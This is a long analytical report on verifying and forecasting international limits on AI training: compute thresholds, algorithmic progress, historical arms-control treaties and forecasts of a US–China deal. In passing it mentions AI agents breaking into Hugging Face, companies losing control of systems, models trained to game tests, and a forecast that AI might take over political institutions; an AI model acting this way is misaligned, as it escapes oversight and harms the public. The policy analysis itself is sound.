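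Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. An early distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's training compute should include the large model's. If a treaty didn't count the large model's compute, developers could use models from before the treaty to train much better ones than the limit would otherwise allow. Inspectors could notice this in training runs above 10^22 operations because they would see the training data.

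### How long a threshold lasts

A compute threshold weakens as algorithms and data improve. The margin is how far the limit lies below the compute that a dangerous model would need. If that compute falls by a factor r each year, a tenfold margin lasts log 10 / log r years:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a given capability | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
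| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, lower figure, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, higher figure, 2023–2025 | 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), covers only pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes post-training and uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, it measures how quickly the least training compute used to reach that level has fallen. The median rate is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average with subjective weights gives 60-fold.

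All the estimates are very uncertain. The 6 in the table could be anything from 1 to 50, and the MIRI post forecasts 20 times in the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 and a range of 2 to 50, so a tenfold margin could last from seven months to more than three years. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and some train their models to do well on the tests. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that 16 to 26 times was a reasonable, perhaps slightly high, estimate of how much the cost of reaching a given test score falls, but an overestimate of algorithmic progress.

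Freezing compute without restricting research would therefore slow AI progress a good deal but not stop it. The Rosetta Stone study estimates that better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year to the capability score, a little more than half of the usual 0.55. By the study's own conversion, the length of the tasks that models can complete would triple each year instead of growing 7.6-fold.

Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but a much lower limit would be easy to break with unmonitored chips. The 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, ten weeks to reach 10^23 and one week to reach 10^22. The draft acknowledges that the permitted cluster would also have to shrink. It would fall below one chip after two and a half years if it shrank threefold each year, or after 14 months if it shrank tenfold.

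Each reduction would also need political approval. The draft lets its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the US and China both agree to keep it. If either country thought it was behind, it might prefer to let the limit weaken.

### Whether a limit would slow research too

A compute limit might also slow algorithmic progress, because some of that progress seems to depend on larger training runs. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If algorithmic efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two models' designs don't differ enough to explain a gain that large.

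*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers a partial explanation: some innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In its experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If so, growth in compute would account for some of the apparent progress in algorithms, and freezing compute would stop that part of it. But the experiments went only up to 10^18 operations, and the results for 10^23 are extrapolations.

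Large advances may also need a lot of compute to discover. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* surveyed past innovations and found that researchers couldn't develop the most important ones in small experiments and then scale them up. However, a limit on individual training runs would still leave a lot of compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of the models it released.

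*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If a treaty limited compute for years, researchers might instead find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Past trends wouldn't show this displacement.

Developers could also use better data to improve models without exceeding the compute limit. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the recent progress, since models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. The MIRI draft's list of restricted research doesn't mention data, so the ban would have to cover data research under "improvements to methods".

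A research ban could therefore matter more than the exact threshold for how long the limit works. Suppose the limit starts with a hundredfold margin and the compute needed for a given capability was falling tenfold a year. Suppose also that a ban cuts research to 10% of its earlier level, the weaker end of Scher's guess. If progress slows in proportion to research, the margin lasts 20 years instead of two. But the researchers who stop may be the least productive, so progress may slow less. If it slows only with the square root of research effort, the margin lasts about six years. Neither estimate holds if AI systems can do the research.

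### The argument over compute thresholds

Two 2024 papers reached different conclusions about how far regulators can rely on compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is very uncertain and changes quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict what a model of a given size will do. She expected the thresholds then in use to fail. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who work on AI governance, called compute an imperfect proxy for risk but the best one available, because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to use it to identify models that need closer scrutiny, but not as the only basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs.

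Later evidence supports Hooker's criticism of fixed compute thresholds. GPT-5 and the gains from distillation show that a newer model can be more capable than an older one despite using less compute, and estimates of algorithmic progress imply that a threshold goes out of date within a few years at most.

Heim and Koessler's narrower claim has held up better. Compute still raises capability when methods stay the same. Ho and Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that compute growth had contributed more to capability gains than better algorithms over the previous decade. Nobody has proposed another measure that regulators could check as easily before training starts.

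Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds as a filter doesn't extend to the MIRI draft, which uses compute to ban training outright. Tests can supplement a filter that misses a dangerous model, but if the ban misses one, its developer is free to continue. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which government institutes would audit models above a threshold, is much closer to what Heim and Koessler had in mind.

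A compute threshold used as a filter also catches a growing number of models, which adds to auditors' work. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 operations came out in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Raising the threshold could reduce the work, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it.

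### Risks that a training limit misses

A training limit does little about models that already exist. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 ran on models that had already been trained, and a limit adopted afterwards would have left those models in place. Criminals could still use published models for cyberattacks, and a company could still lose control of a system it trained before the limit.

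Deleting a dangerous model may not help. Barnett notes that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted its copies might therefore be unable to prove it to others. He considers algorithmic progress and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas states that refuse inspections could later change their minds.

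Dangerous capabilities also spread quickly. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index (an earlier Epoch AI figure was three months). In cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. So if an alarming AI cyberattack prompted treaty negotiations that took even a year, models with abilities similar to the one used in the attack would probably be available to download before the treaty took effect.

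The share of risk in the formula therefore falls the longer governments wait. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues permits the use of existing models because, as of August 2025, they didn't obviously seem able to speed up the development of superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old. Epoch AI has since found signs that AI is speeding up work on OpenAI's Codex software, where contributors merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This is weak evidence about AI research as a whole, but if models could do most of the research, a treaty would need to cover how people use them.

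### Other things a treaty could limit

Some proposals limit several things at once. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wanted special approval for any general model that used more than 10^25 operations, had more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) or was likely to be more capable than GPT-4. The alternatives to training compute are harder to check or miss other risks:

| What the treaty limits | What inspectors would need | Main weakness |
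| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | Access to the model or its memory use | Small models can match larger ones after distillation or reasoning training |
| Measured capabilities | Thorough tests of the trained model | The dangerous model already exists when testing starts |
| Total number of AI chips | Chip counts and factory monitoring | Ordinary AI services lose computing power too |
| What people use models for | Constant monitoring, even of small clusters | Very intrusive, and it may not work |

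A limit on capabilities is closest to what governments care about but hardest to apply before training. Inspectors could test a model repeatedly during training. The MIRI draft proposes something similar for mid-sized runs, which its technical body could pause if a model showed worrying abilities. The testers would need access to a rival country's unfinished model. A model that did poorly on the tests might also do better after further training.

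A limit on the total number of chips would restrict experiments as well as final training runs, so it might slow algorithmic progress more than a limit on each run. The MIRI draft lets the US and China agree on annual limits to chip production, mainly so that neither can stockpile enough chips to race ahead after leaving the treaty. Limiting chips would be expensive because companies use the same chips to run existing AI services.

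Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which could stop developers from splitting a large training run among many small sites. Inspectors would need to know only the number and specifications of the chips, not the code. The limit would do little against a model small enough to train within it.

### A value for effectiveness

The threshold calculations give a rough value for displacement over ten years if the risk is spread evenly over the decade and a limit with a hundredfold margin works fully until the margin runs out. With no research restrictions, the margin lasts 4.2 years if the compute needed falls threefold a year and two years if it falls tenfold, so displacement is between 0.58 and 0.8. With research at 10% of its earlier level, the margin lasts six years or more, and displacement is at most about 0.4. The true margin is unknown because nobody knows how much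 compute a catastrophic model would need.

The table uses 0.7 and 0.3 for displacement. The other inputs are judgements.

| Agreement | Share of risk | Cut | Displacement | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training limit and research restrictions, before dangerous models exist | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Training limit only, before dangerous models exist | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
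| Training limit and research restrictions, after dangerous models are public | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The 0.5 in the running example is therefore defensible only for a strict, early treaty. A late treaty would do about half as much good even if it restricted research, and an early treaty that only limited training would do less than half as much. For a treaty of unknown timing and strictness, 0.3 seems a reasonable middle value, which would make the risk reduction in the example 0.38 percentage points.

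Research restrictions more than double effectiveness in the table, but an estimate that includes that gain also has to use the lower probability that states will sign a stricter treaty.

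## Case histories: effects on states outside the treaty and on violators

The effectiveness estimates assume that states outside an agreement behave as if it didn't exist. The tree in the running example, however, assumes that an agreement governments sign but never bring into force still lowers the risk, from the baseline 10% to 9%. Both assumptions are guesses. The bans on nuclear tests, landmines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons give some idea of how much a treaty changes the behaviour of outsiders and of members who want to break it.

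### How a treaty can influence states it doesn't bind

A norm is a shared standard of behaviour, and stigma is the disapproval that states or companies face when they break one. A treaty can strengthen both, even for those it does not bind. A government that wants votes, loans or trade deals may avoid doing something that most other governments have condemned in writing.

Allies can apply more pressure because they can withhold cooperation. Finland and Sweden plan to fight together, but Sweden interprets the landmine ban strictly. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), predicts that this will make joint operations difficult now that Finland is bringing mines back.

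Even in states outside a treaty, campaigners can make a banned weapon politically harder to support, and companies may decide to stop making it. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, although the US never joined the 2008 treaty banning them. The Obama administration had blocked a shipment to Saudi Arabia, and Textron said the political climate made export approvals hard to get. Some banks and pension funds also refuse to finance companies that make banned weapons. This pressure didn't prevent the US from sending Ukraine cluster shells from its own stocks in 2023.

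A treaty also makes criticism easier by drawing a clear line. Underground nuclear tests by established nuclear powers were fairly routine before 1996, but any nuclear explosion since then has been an international incident.

### Nuclear tests before and after 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, so it offers the best evidence on what an unratified treaty can do. States carried out 2,046 nuclear tests before it opened for signature in September 1996 and have carried out ten since. The yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* make the treaty look less impressive:

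| Period | Tests | Average per year | Who tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981–1984 | 211 | 53 | US, Soviet Union, UK, France, China |
| 1985–1988 | 146 | 37 | the same five |
| 1989–1992 | 68 | 17 | the same five |
| 1993–1996 | 13 | 3 | France, China |
| since 1997 | 10 | 0.3 | India, Pakistan, North Korea |

Most of the decline in nuclear testing came with the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the UK in 1991 and the US in 1992, and negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began only in 1994. Von Stein found the same pattern with the IMF, where countries changed their policy first and signed afterwards.

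Hall (2026) recounts in *30 years later* that France and China were still testing nuclear weapons, and that both said they needed a last series before they could accept a ban. France tested five times in 1995 and once in January 1996. China conducted its last known test eight weeks before the test-ban treaty opened for signature. The approaching ban may therefore have brought some tests forward.

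The treaty's most plausible effect was on China. China had tested nuclear weapons about 1.4 times a year since 1964, and at that rate would have carried out some 40 more tests by now. The treaty is only one of several possible explanations for why it stopped.

Self-interest explains American restraint well. The US has carried out 1,030 nuclear tests, far more than anyone else, and can study its weapons with computer simulations. Experts told Losey (*Experts*, 2025) that if the US resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. This reasoning can't explain why China stopped, since China has tested only 45 times and would have more to learn from further tests.

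Reciprocity better explains why China has not resumed nuclear testing, since a Chinese test would probably have led to American and Russian ones. Russia's deputy foreign minister has said that Russia would resume testing only if the US did so first, according to the Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

But the treaty may have made reciprocity easier. To reciprocate, each government needs to know what counts as a test and whether the others have carried one out. The treaty supplied the definition, and its organisation built the monitoring network. About 90% of the network's planned 337 facilities already send data, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*. So the treaty could have helped even if no government cared about the norm against testing for its own sake.

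The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty didn't stop India, Pakistan and North Korea, which refused to sign it and have carried out all ten nuclear tests since 1996. Many Indian policymakers thought the test-ban talks put India at a disadvantage, according to NTI's *Nuclear Testing*, so the negotiations may have encouraged India to test in 1998. Pakistan followed two weeks later. Both countries then declared testing moratoriums, which they have kept.

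The norm against nuclear testing is now under more strain than at any time since 1998. The US accuses China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020, and President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". The seismic data are inconclusive (Daryl Kimball, *The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association, 2026), and nobody can demand an inspection of the site because the treaty isn't in force. An unratified AI treaty would probably have the same weakness, and AI has no equivalent of the seismic network.

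The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere gives an idea of how long states outside a treaty can take to follow its rules. France and China didn't join, and they took 11 and 17 years to move all their tests underground, as the ban required of its members. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, a year after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice. China carried out all 23 of its atmospheric tests after the ban had opened for signature, the last in 1980.

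### Landmines

The 1997 landmine ban seems to have changed the behaviour of some states outside it for a while. Campaigners count more than 50 countries that once made antipersonnel mines, which a person's step or touch sets off. In late 2025, ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual report, listed 12 states outside the treaty as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively producing or developing the mines. By then, treaty members had destroyed more than 55 million mines.

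Self-interest accounts for part of this. The US stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, so the treaty can't have caused that decision. It may have helped the policy last until late 2024, when the US sent mines to Ukraine.

States outside the mine ban treaty that are fighting a war have mostly ignored the ban. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and Myanmar's army has used more of them in recent years. Iran and North Korea lay them along their borders. In 2025 mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Trump administration has relaxed US policy on mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports evidence that American aircraft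 may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines.

The recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty are worrying for an AI treaty because they show that members may leave when a banned weapon becomes useful to them. No state had left before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that June, Finland in July and Poland in August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later.

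Five of the treaty's 166 members have left. Most members had little reason to want mines, but all five were among the seven with the strongest reason to break the treaty. Those seven share a land border with Russia and are not its allies. Ukraine, another of the seven, can't legally leave during a war, so it has declared the treaty suspended, which the treaty doesn't allow. The Monitor reports that Ukraine makes and uses mines. Of the seven, only Norway still keeps to the ban.

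FOI attributes Finland's change of mind partly to political shifts in the US and Finland and to Finland's demographic and economic conditions, but mainly to what Finnish planners learned about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine. The ban was also unequal from the start. Delval and Rogers (2026) point out in *Legality and Reality* that Russia's neighbours joined one after another while Russia, China and the US stayed out. An AI limit that bound the US and its allies but not China would have the same weakness.

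The ban still slows rearming. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed its stockpile. It announced its withdrawal in April 2025, but expects to sign contracts for a million new mines only by the end of 2027 and to start production in 2028, according to Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million*. It could buy abroad, but many of its defence partners can't sell mines because they are still members. Poland is moving faster. It plans to acquire 14.7 million mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026), and production could start by the end of this year. The campaign has asked the UN, the EU and several governments to persuade both countries to drop their plans.

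A delay of one to three years would be valuable with AI, but most of Finland's delay comes from having destroyed its mines. An AI treaty that left chips intact in monitored data centres would give the other side much less time, because a state that withdrew could start using them again almost at once.

### Syria and chemical weapons

Syria was outside the Chemical Weapons Convention when its civil war began, although it had joined the 1925 protocol that bans the use of poison gas. In August 2013 its forces killed hundreds of people with sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus. The US prepared air strikes, and Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention within a month of the Ghouta attack. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

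The threat of force was the main cause here, so the case is weak evidence for the effect of stigma alone. But the norm against chemical weapons helps to explain why the US made the threat. Around 100,000 people had already died in the war, mostly from conventional weapons, and the US had not prepared to attack the government over those deaths. President Obama had singled out chemical weapons as a "red line" a year earlier.

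Chemical attacks in Syria continued after it joined the convention. In *Nowhere to Hide*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, Schneider and Lütkefend (2019) counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war. They attributed about 98% to the government and dated about 90% after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine, which Syria didn't have to hand over because factories use it in large quantities, although the convention forbids using it as a weapon. The government also used sarin again in 2017, after inspectors had found its declaration to be false.

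The US launched missiles at a Syrian air base after the 2017 chemical attack, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. Reported chemical attacks became rare after that, but the government had won most of the war by then, so the strikes may not be the reason. Russia used its Security Council veto to end the main international investigation into who was responsible. Inspectors got much better access only after the government fell in December 2024.

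Disarmament removed Syria's deadliest chemicals, so it probably saved lives. But it pushed the government towards a substitute that no treaty could take away, and AI developers would have substitutes too. Syria is also a poor model for penalties, because no country could threaten the US or China with air strikes at an acceptable risk.

### The nuclear weapons ban

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and none took part in the negotiations. The US, Britain and France said at the time that they never intended to join. They argue that nuclear deterrence keeps the peace and that the treaty does nothing about the threats that make deterrence necessary.

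The pressures that worked on some landmine producers barely apply to these states. Most of their allies rely on American nuclear protection, so they do not want to shame the US into giving up its weapons. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to attend the talks, and it cast the only vote against the treaty. Governments pay for the weapons, so manufacturers can do without investors who object. Some banks and pension funds refuse to invest, but others have replaced them.

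The treaty also requires nuclear-armed states to commit to full disarmament at once. Under an ordinary arms limit, each side accepts limits in return for limits on its rival, but a state that joined this treaty alone would disarm while its rivals kept their weapons. The members include South Africa and Kazakhstan, which once had nuclear weapons on their soil, but both had got rid of them more than 20 years before the treaty existed.

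Supporters expect the stigma to work over decades, and nine years is too short to rule that out. But nine years is already long compared with the periods that matter for AI.

### Do states give up only what they don't need?

Sceptics explain most of this record without appealing to norms. On their account, states banned landmines when they expected no land war, stopped nuclear tests when they had enough data, and refused to ban nuclear weapons because they still relied on them. This is close to the argument of Downs and colleagues that treaties mostly require little change from states. The events on Russia's border fit this argument very well.

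Researchers can separate the norm's effect from self-interest by looking for cases where breaking the norm would have been useful and fairly safe. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) does this for US decisions about using nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain why the US didn't use them against Iraq in 1991, since Iraq had none. Tannenwald found that officials considered the weapons unacceptable for reasons beyond their military drawbacks. But the US was also winning easily with conventional weapons, so it is hard to tell how much the taboo affected the decision.

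*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans' support for using a nuclear weapon depends on how effective it would be. Respondents read an invented news story about a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb, and chose between a conventional strike and a nuclear one. When both were equally likely to succeed, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed, about half did. For many respondents, then, the objection to nuclear use depended on how much it would reduce the chance of success. Leaders may feel the taboo more strongly than survey respondents, since they would have to live with the consequences, but the experiment supports the main point made by sceptics of the taboo.

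The best reply is that a treaty can change what states need. The US built its simulation programme in the 1990s largely to maintain its nuclear weapons without testing, and that programme now makes the test ban easier to keep. Landmines are a partial example, since armies that gave them up bought other border defences. Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the landmine campaign, also points out that mines were cheap and that nearly every army had them. Governments gave them up after campaigners persuaded the public that the harm to civilians outweighed the mines' military value.

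Both sides may be right, depending on how much a state would gain by breaking the norm. A norm seems able to stop a state from doing something mildly useful, but only to slow down something very useful or make it more expensive. China's restraint on testing is the strongest evidence that a norm can do more, but China could be holding back because other states are.

### Stigma around advanced AI

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. About 68,000 people had signed by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper that compares such a ban with the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way to carry out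 the ban. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable.

Nobody has shown that this has made any company stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The poll probably also overstates how strongly people feel. Its question didn't mention China winning the race, and in the nuclear experiment much of the opposition disappeared once the forbidden option worked better.

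Several features of AI make stigma less effective than it was with weapons:

- Landmines leave amputees and nuclear tests leave seismic signals, but a training run leaves no mark that the public can see. Other governments can't shame a state for something they don't know about.
- The same training run that brings superintelligence closer also produces a better product, which millions of people may want. Hardly anyone outside an army ever wanted a landmine.
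- The money is of a different order. Finland's whole order of mines will cost about €100 million, a tiny fraction of Alibaba's plan.
- "No nuclear explosions" is an unusually clear line, and governments still argue about very small ones. Nobody has an agreed test for whether a model is close to superintelligence.

A compute threshold would be a clearer line than a ban on superintelligence, but few people will feel moral outrage when a developer exceeds 10^24 operations. The rules that inspectors could check are therefore not the ones whose violation is most likely to attract stigma. A treaty might work best with both a simple public prohibition on superintelligence and a technical annex that sets the thresholds.

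Suppliers and researchers could matter more for AI than they did for weapons. Ukrainians can print mines on 3D printers, but an AI project in a state outside the treaty would stop if one or two of the companies that make advanced chips refused to supply it. These companies are unlikely to refuse on moral grounds alone, but a treaty among their governments could require them to. Many AI researchers already worry about the risk. If the best ones refused to work on forbidden projects, a government would find it harder to start one, at least until AI systems could do the research.

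Campaigners against landmines could bring survivors to the negotiations, while opponents of superintelligence are mostly warning about something that hasn't happened. A serious AI accident would give them victims to point to, which could quickly strengthen their case.

Finland is an example of how a country's own needs can weaken its advocacy. *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026) connects Finland's return to landmines with its campaign for global control of AI. Other governments may reasonably wonder whether Finland would keep to an AI limit if Russia gained an advantage by ignoring it.

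### Putting norms into the tree

In the tree, the branch for agreements that are signed but never take force has a 9% probability. The slightly lower risk on that branch accounts for the whole difference between the tree's answer of 0.72 percentage points and the formula's 0.63.

It is better to treat the norm as a weak treaty. The risk then falls by the share of would-be violations that the norm prevents, multiplied by effectiveness and the baseline risk. The middle value for the share prevented was 0.4 for a treaty in force. Even with the landmine ban in force, only one-seventh of the members under the most pressure from Russia kept to it, so about 0.1 seems generous enough for an AI treaty that isn't in force. With effectiveness at 0.5, as in the example, the risk falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 points.

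| What the unratified agreement does | Risk in that row | Total risk reduction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevents a fifth of would-be violations | 9% | 0.72 |
| Prevents a tenth | 9.5% | 0.68 |
| Nothing | 10% | 0.63 |
| Sets off a rush to finish before the limit | 10.5% | 0.59 |

The last row accounts for what France and China did in 1995 and 1996. The choice hardly matters here because all four answers are within 0.13 points of each other. It would matter more if governments were likely to sign an agreement but unlikely to ratify it.

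An agreement that enters into force and later collapses needs a different value because it restrains its members while it lasts. If the risk is spread evenly over ten years and the parties comply for five before one leaves, the agreement achieves about half of its full risk reduction. That is far more than a norm is likely to add afterwards.

When the agreement is in force but some states stay outside, the norm's influence on those states is part of effectiveness. Suppose outsiders account for 30% of the restricted activity, so the cut is 0.7. If the share of risk is 0.8 and displacement is 0.3, effectiveness is 0.39. If the norm persuades outsiders to give up a tenth of their activity, the cut rises to 0.73 and effectiveness to 0.41. In the running example this adds about 0.02 points. An estimator who has already assumed that outsiders will be cautious shouldn't count this effect again.

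The most likely outcome in the example, at 70%, is that states never sign. Lowering the risk in that case by only 0.1 points would add 0.07 points to the total reduction, more than the norm adds in either of the other cases. A failed campaign for a treaty might do this by making companies more careful. But most public worry about AI exists whether or not anyone pursues a treaty, and the baseline risk already includes its effects. Only the worry that the campaign itself creates should count, and there is no good evidence on how large that is.

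## Forecasts: what people who estimate AI agreements expect

In the running example, states have a 70% chance of never signing an agreement. Treaty records are a poor check on that number because nobody counts the proposals that failed. A few people have estimated the chance of a US–China AI agreement directly, either by breaking it into steps or by betting on it.

### Guest's chain

Oliver Guest's 2023 estimate for CHARTS, the proposed US–China limit on dangerous training runs, rests on two assumptions. The first is that policymakers and the public in both countries have a "risk awareness moment", after which extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The second is strong advocacy, with at least ten people working mainly on bringing the agreement about, at a time when only about 100 people worked on AI governance out of concern for humanity's long-term future. These advocates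 would also accept some loss of credibility, as the makers of *Slaughterbots*, a film about killer drones, reportedly did among US officials.

Given those conditions, Guest makes two estimates:

- a 60% chance that the US and some of its allies informally agree on what kind of deal they want with China;
- a 70% chance that, if they do, serious negotiations with China begin.

Multiplying them gives 42%, which Guest rounds to 40%. By "serious" he means that all sides negotiate in good faith and want a deal enough to eventually reach one, unless a catastrophe comes first or it becomes too late to reduce the risk. The 40% is therefore the chance that governments would reach an agreement given enough time, not just the chance that they start talking. Multiplying it by a further chance that the talks succeed would count the possibility of failure twice.

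Both numbers are judgements. The first is as high as 60% because, after a risk awareness moment, most people would accept that the danger is high and that CHARTS would reduce it. It isn't higher because of distrust of China, the burden of inspections and the wish to avoid constraints. By the second step the US would already want a deal, and the main remaining worry is that the two sides can't agree on terms, for example because one rejects adequate inspections.

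The US and its allies may not need to agree among themselves first. Guest thought there was a 50% chance that this was the easiest route and a 30% chance that direct talks between the US and China were, but his chain covers only the first route. In 2026 Trump and Xi set up their AI dialogue directly. If the allies failed to agree 40% of the time, but direct talks became serious in a quarter of those cases, the 42% would rise to 52%.

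The other two numbers in the chain, already compared with the treaty records, are four years to signature (90% range two to eight) and then a 70% chance that the agreement is in force or mostly followed within six months. Guest had thought less about the 70%, and guessed that two more months of work could move it to anywhere between 40% and 80%. Because it includes some informal compliance, it may overstate the probability of entry into force.

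Guest didn't estimate an overall probability. To do so, he would have needed to estimate the chance of a risk awareness moment, the time left after it, and the danger during the negotiations.

### Whether there would be enough time

Guest's range for the negotiating time fits a lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards long delays. With that assumption, the chance of an agreement depends heavily on how many years lie between the risk awareness moment and the date after which an agreement no longer helps:

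| Years available | Talks finish in time | Agreement signed in time (× 0.42) | Also in force or mostly followed within six months (× 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| 4 | 50% | 21% | 15% |
| 6 | 83% | 35% | 24% |
| 8 | 95% | 40% | 28% |

Later in 2023, another researcher tried to supply what was missing, looking only at policymakers. The researcher put the chance that a risk awareness moment was already under way at 44% in the US and 57% in China. In a second scenario, where the moment was still two or three years off, the chance that it would arrive by 2026 was 60%.

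The follow-up then considered what could make CHARTS useless. All three possibilities depend on when "transformative" AI arrives, meaning software that could raise the world's economic growth above 20% a year:

- AI might become so efficient that controlling chips no longer controls AI (20–40% likely, within two years either side of transformative AI).
- An AI system might take over political institutions (more than 80% likely within a year of transformative AI).
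- Economies might depend on AI so much that governments couldn't afford to restrict it (60–80% likely, about two years before transformative AI).

Overall, the follow-up estimated at least a 40% chance that there would be enough time. This is a best guess, but the follow-up's inputs roughly reproduce it. If the risk awareness moment comes in 2026, negotiations take four years and setting up inspections takes another, the agreement would start working in 2031. Assuming it stops being useful two years before transformative AI, it would be in time only if transformative AI arrived after 2033. The follow-up used a literature review that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2045. Linear interpolation gives a 26% chance of arrival by 2033, which leaves a 74% chance that the agreement would be in time. Multiplying by the 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026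 gives 44%.

The 2045 median now looks late. In October 2025, 627 forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page expected AIs to be writing programs that can program AIs by about April 2028. That is a less demanding milestone than transformative AI, but it suggests the window for an agreement is shorter than the follow-up assumed. If governments became alarmed in 2027 and an agreement stopped helping in 2031, the window would be four years and the chance of a signed agreement only 21%.

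It is also hard to tell whether a risk awareness moment has happened. The follow-up listed events that might cause one, including a serious incident in which AI systems caused harm or deceived people, a new generation of models such as GPT-5, and calls from influential people for a moratorium. All of these have now happened to some degree, yet neither government has proposed a limit on AI development. Perhaps governments are harder to alarm than the follow-up assumed, or perhaps alarmed governments are less willing to act. Guest's definition doesn't settle this, because it requires only that extreme measures become possible. His 40% can't be scored unless people can tell whether its condition was met.

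### Crowd forecasts

In the most relevant crowd forecast, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance in June 2026 that the US and China would reach an agreement before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. The forecast predates the September summit and the incident channel. The forecasters gave a 23% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project in the same period. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario depends on a US–China deal by 2029, so this forecast implies that the scenario is unlikely.

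Two older Metaculus questions cover broader treaties that "control or monitor" AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the US and China will sign such a treaty, and *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* asks whether one will bind them both.

| Question | Date of forecast | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
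| Signed | late 2024 | 35% | 58% | 70% |
| Signed | October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
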